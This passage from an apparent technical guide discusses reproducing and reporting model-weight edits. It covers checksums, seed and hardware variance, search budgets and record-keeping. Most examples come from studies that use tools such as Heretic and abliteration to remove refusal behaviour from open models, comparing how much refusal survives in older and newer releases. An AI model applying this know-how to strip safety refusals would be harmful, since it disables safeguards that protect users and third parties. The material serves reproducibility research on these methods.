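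These are the largest changes among many combinations of model, method and target, and Siu and colleagues do not claim to know their causes. The political shifts are still a useful warning, because an arithmetic benchmark or a fluency score would probably not detect them. For an edit meant only to make customer emails more formal, it would be sensible to also test whether the model still corrects a customer's mistake and recommends the same products as before.

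## Reproducing an edit

Someone who repeats a published edit may want to get the same weights, the same measured effect, or the same conclusion on other models and prompts. They can achieve one of these without the others, because identical weights can give different results in different software, and two edits can support the same conclusion even if their weights differ.

| Factor | What it can change |
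|---|---|
| Model revision | The matrices that the edit starts from, and the direction estimated from them |
| Chat template | The recorded activations, and the answers in the test |
| Prompt sample | The direction, the choice of settings, or the test result, depending on where the prompts are used |
| Precision | The direction, the saved weights and the model's borderline choices between tokens |
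| Hardware | The same things, through small differences in rounding |
| Random seed | Which settings a search tries, and any random step in the method |
| Search budget | How many settings compete |
| Selection rule | Which of them becomes the published edit |
| Decoding | The answers, but not the weights |
| Scorer | The measured effect, and also the weights if a search relies on it |

Decoding settings can greatly affect a model's answers. Young cites a study in which changing only these settings raised the rate of misaligned answers in 11 open models from 0% to more than 95%.

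### The same weights

Copying the published file is the easiest way to get the same weights. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the copy is exact. In his 2026 study, Young used SHA-256 checksums to confirm that the ten smaller edited models he uploaded matched the ones he had tested. He tested the larger models using copies downloaded from the published repositories.

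Rebuilding an edit from its settings is less dependable. Heretic's ARA method fits each weight change by numerical optimisation, and exporting a model repeats that optimisation. Young ran all eight main ARA searches on one type of GPU, then rebuilt four of the edits on another type and four on the original type. On the 100 prompts used in the search, the number of refusals changed by 5 to 9 for each edit rebuilt on the other type, and by at most 2 for each edit rebuilt on the original type. If the four large changes had been distributed at random among the eight edits, the probability of all four being in the same GPU group would be 2 in 70, or 0.029.

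The groups differed in model family as well as hardware, with the Qwen and Gemma models in one and the OLMo and Mistral models in the other. However, two smaller Qwen edits rebuilt on their original GPU changed by only one refusal each, which makes the hardware a more likely cause than the model family. The direction-based methods showed no clear hardware effect. Publishing the fitted ARA adapter would avoid repeating the optimisation.

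Models with identical weight files can also behave differently. Gemma 2 limits the size of its attention scores, and a line in its configuration file selects code that applies this limit. The software that saved Young's five edited Gemma 2 models dropped that line. When he loaded them with the standard library, their first-token divergence from the original was 0.40 to 0.49. Restoring the line reduced it to 0.07 to 0.11 without changing the weights. A checksum of the weight files can't detect this fault, so the configuration needs one too. The study's main results were unaffected because the engine that produced them applied the limit anyway.

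### Two runs ten points apart

To find out how much a result depends on the random seed, Young repeated ten searches, covering five methods on each of two small Qwen models. Let d be the difference in refusal rate between the two runs of a search. The standard deviation of a single run is then

σ = √(Σd² / 2n)

where n is 10, the number of repeated searches. The 2 is there because the difference between two independent runs has twice the variance of one run. The estimate was 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1.

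Suppose that two edits, each from one search, leave refusal rates of 30% and 40%. The standard deviation of their difference is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so the observed gap of 10 points is 0.77 standard deviations. If the two methods were equally effective on average, single runs would differ by at least 10 points about 44% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from roughly −15 to +35 points, so it's unclear which edit has the larger effect.

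Averaging the results of several searches is more useful than testing one edit on more prompts. With 972 prompts, the margin of error from the choice of prompts is at most about 3 points, but it applies only to the edit that one search found. Results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so each method needs about seven runs before a 10-point gap between the averages exceeds two standard errors of the difference.

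Most of the variation seems to come from the search finding different settings, not from testing the same settings twice. After a crash, one of the main searches restarted its random sequence and repeated some earlier trials. For each of the six trials it completed twice, the two refusal counts differed by at most 1 out of 100.

The figure of 9.2 is uncertain. Three of the repeated searches also used a smaller batch size, and without them the estimate falls to 7.2. The variation may also depend on the refusal rate. Another model that fits the ten pairs about equally well gives a standard deviation of 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%. The variation will differ for other behaviours and tools, so someone studying formal tone, for example, would have to measure it again.

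### Older and newer releases

In a November 2026 study, Young tested whether refusal is harder to remove from newer models. He or she compared five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, and made every edit in Heretic 2.0 with the same 100-trial budget and divergence limit of 0.1. The final test used 972 harmful prompts kept out of the search, although 44 of them turned out to match prompts in the dataset that supplied the search prompts.

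The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column gives the average across three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
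| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young had predicted that the newer model in each pair would keep more refusal after every method. None of the four larger pairs fit this prediction. The small pair did with the first seed, but with the second seed the difference between its models after ARA fell from 14.2 points to zero.

Run-to-run variation adds a margin of about 15 points to the direction-based averages for the larger pairs and about 25 points to the ARA results. Four differences in the two right-hand columns are larger than their margins: the direction-based increases for OLMo and the small pair, the ARA increase for Qwen and, only slightly, the ARA decrease for Gemma. If the variation depends on the refusal rate, only the direction-based increase for OLMo is larger than its margin. At the upper end of the uncertainty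 in this second model of the variation, that increase is no longer clear either.

The source of the prompts changed the Gemma result. Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled himself. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused 6.8 points less often than the older one on the public prompts, but 49.3 points more often on the code prompts. The weighted average is

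(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972 = +4.7

The overall increase therefore comes entirely from one-fifth of the prompts. A test with only the public sets would have found a decrease. For OLMo, both sources showed an increase, though it was much larger on the public prompts.

The editing method mattered just as much. In the Gemma pair, removing a plain difference in means left 16.4 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, while ARA left 26.0 points less. The plain edit left the newer model's refusal rate at about its original level, so someone who tried only that edit could have concluded that the model is hard to edit by any method.

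In three of the four larger pairs, Young's changes to the divergence limit also changed whether ARA or the direction-based methods lost more of their effect on the newer model. This is weaker evidence than the final test because it relies on keyword counts from the prompts that guided the search.

A report should give the refusal rates both before and after an edit. Before editing, the newer Mistral model's refusal rate was 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's, and afterwards the two rates were almost the same. The newer model could correctly be described as equally easy to edit, because about the same amount of refusal remained, or as easier, because the edit removed more.

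The study is a single-author preprint with one search for each main combination of model and method. Its estimate of run-to-run variation comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and may not hold for larger models. All main searches used the same seed, so searches with the same range of settings shared their first 30 random trials. Young did not preregister the study, and he added several analyses after seeing the results. Paired models also differ in size, architecture and training, so even the OLMo result doesn't show what made the newer release harder to edit. The results are good evidence against a uniform trend, but the result for any one pair is provisional.

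### Fixed seeds and unequal budgets

In a December 2025 comparison of four tools, Young fixed the random seed at 42, recorded the revision of every model, used deterministic GPU operations where possible, and archived the configurations, edited weights and raw benchmark outputs. These steps help others check his calculations. But the published differences between tools come from single runs, so readers can't tell how much they would change with a different seed.

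The tools also had unequal budgets, since Heretic ran 50 trials and each single-pass tool made one edit. Numerical precision also varied, because llm-abliteration worked in 4-bit format.

Running more trials makes a search more likely to find a good edit, but it also makes the best score more likely to be partly luck. Suppose 50 settings for reducing formality would all leave 30% of answers formal in the long run. On a random sample of 100 requests, each score has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the lowest score, which the search reports, will average about 20%, or 10 points too low. Searches usually reuse the same requests for every trial, which makes the scores less independent and the error smaller. Testing the selected edit on new requests removes this bias.

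The 2026 study gave each method 100 trials, but the searches differed in length and thoroughness. On the larger models, the median search took 18 minutes for direction-based methods and 81 minutes for ARA. The methods also had between 6 and 11 settings to adjust, and 100 trials cover a smaller share of the possible combinations when there are more settings. Eight of the 42 main searches were still improving after trial 75. A fair comparison would report results at several trial counts, along with the time each took.

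### What the tools record

Heretic keeps the most complete record described here. When it uploads a model edited with one of its built-in methods, it includes a manifest, a set of files that describe how the model was made. The manifest contains the configuration, a journal of the search trials, the required software and checksums of the weights. Another user can repeat the search and export from these files, although the manifests in Young's study include a warning that the result may differ.

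The journal stores each trial's refusal count and divergence, but not which prompts the model refused. If a repeated run gives the same refusal count, the user can't tell from the journal whether the model refused the same prompts. The configurations in Young's study also named the prompt datasets without fixing their revisions, so a later download could contain different prompts.

Modified code also makes an edit harder to reproduce. Some of Young's searches used an altered copy of Heretic, but their run records listed the public version. He had saved the correct version separately. Methods that required the altered copy had no manifest.

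AI Steerability 360 lets users describe an edit in code. An example by Miehling and colleagues specifies the contrasting data, how to estimate the direction, the layer, the strength and the tokens to change. This is enough to understand the edit, but the example gives neither a random seed nor a model revision. The toolkit can repeat each request to measure variation from sampling, but the vector stays fixed, so the repeats don't measure the variation that would come from estimating the vector again.

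A user needs both the measured directions and the configuration file to repeat an llm-abliteration edit exactly. The directions take up very little space, so they are worth saving with any tool.

### A minimal record

A record should include enough information for a reader to repeat the edit and the test, and to judge whether a different result is surprising. The following example uses invented values for an edit that makes a model write more formally.

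| Item | Entry for the formal-tone edit |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact revision, and checksums of the weights and configuration; 16-bit weights, not quantised |
| Software and hardware | Version of each library, exact version of any modified code, attention implementation, GPU type, batch size of 16 |
| Prompt format | The model's own chat template, no system prompt, reasoning switched off |
| Prompts for the direction | 128 formal and 128 casual requests, matched by topic, drawn from a saved pool of 1,000 pairs |
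| Direction | Formal mean minus casual mean at the last template token, output of `layers[10]`, length 5, saved with a checksum |
| Edit | Add 0.5 times the unscaled direction to every token after the prompt, while the model runs |
| Numerical tests | Strength 0 leaves the token scores unchanged; strength 0.5 raises the component along the direction by 2.5 |
| Search and selection | Five layers and six strengths tried on 50 separate requests; highest formality among edits that kept at least 95% of answers relevant |
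| Final test | 200 new requests, half for emails and half for reports; highest-scoring token chosen each time, up to 256 tokens |
| Scorer | Name and revision of the judge model, with its full instructions |
| Intended effect | 20% formal answers without the edit; 62%, 71%, 66%, 58% and 68% in five runs |
| Side effects | Relevance, arithmetic accuracy and whole-answer divergence for each run |
| Saved results | Every answer and score, listed by request |

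In this example, each of the five runs draws a new sample of prompts from the pool and repeats the whole search. The search tries every combination in a fixed grid, so with the same prompts it would select the same edit whatever the seed, and the runs would show almost no variation.

The five results average 65%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If results roughly follow a normal distribution, 95% of new runs should fall between about 50% and 80%, allowing for the uncertainty in an average of only five runs. If another researcher repeats the procedure once and gets 55%, that result is therefore compatible with the published one. A result of 35% would be a reason to compare the two records item by item, starting with the checksums and the saved direction.
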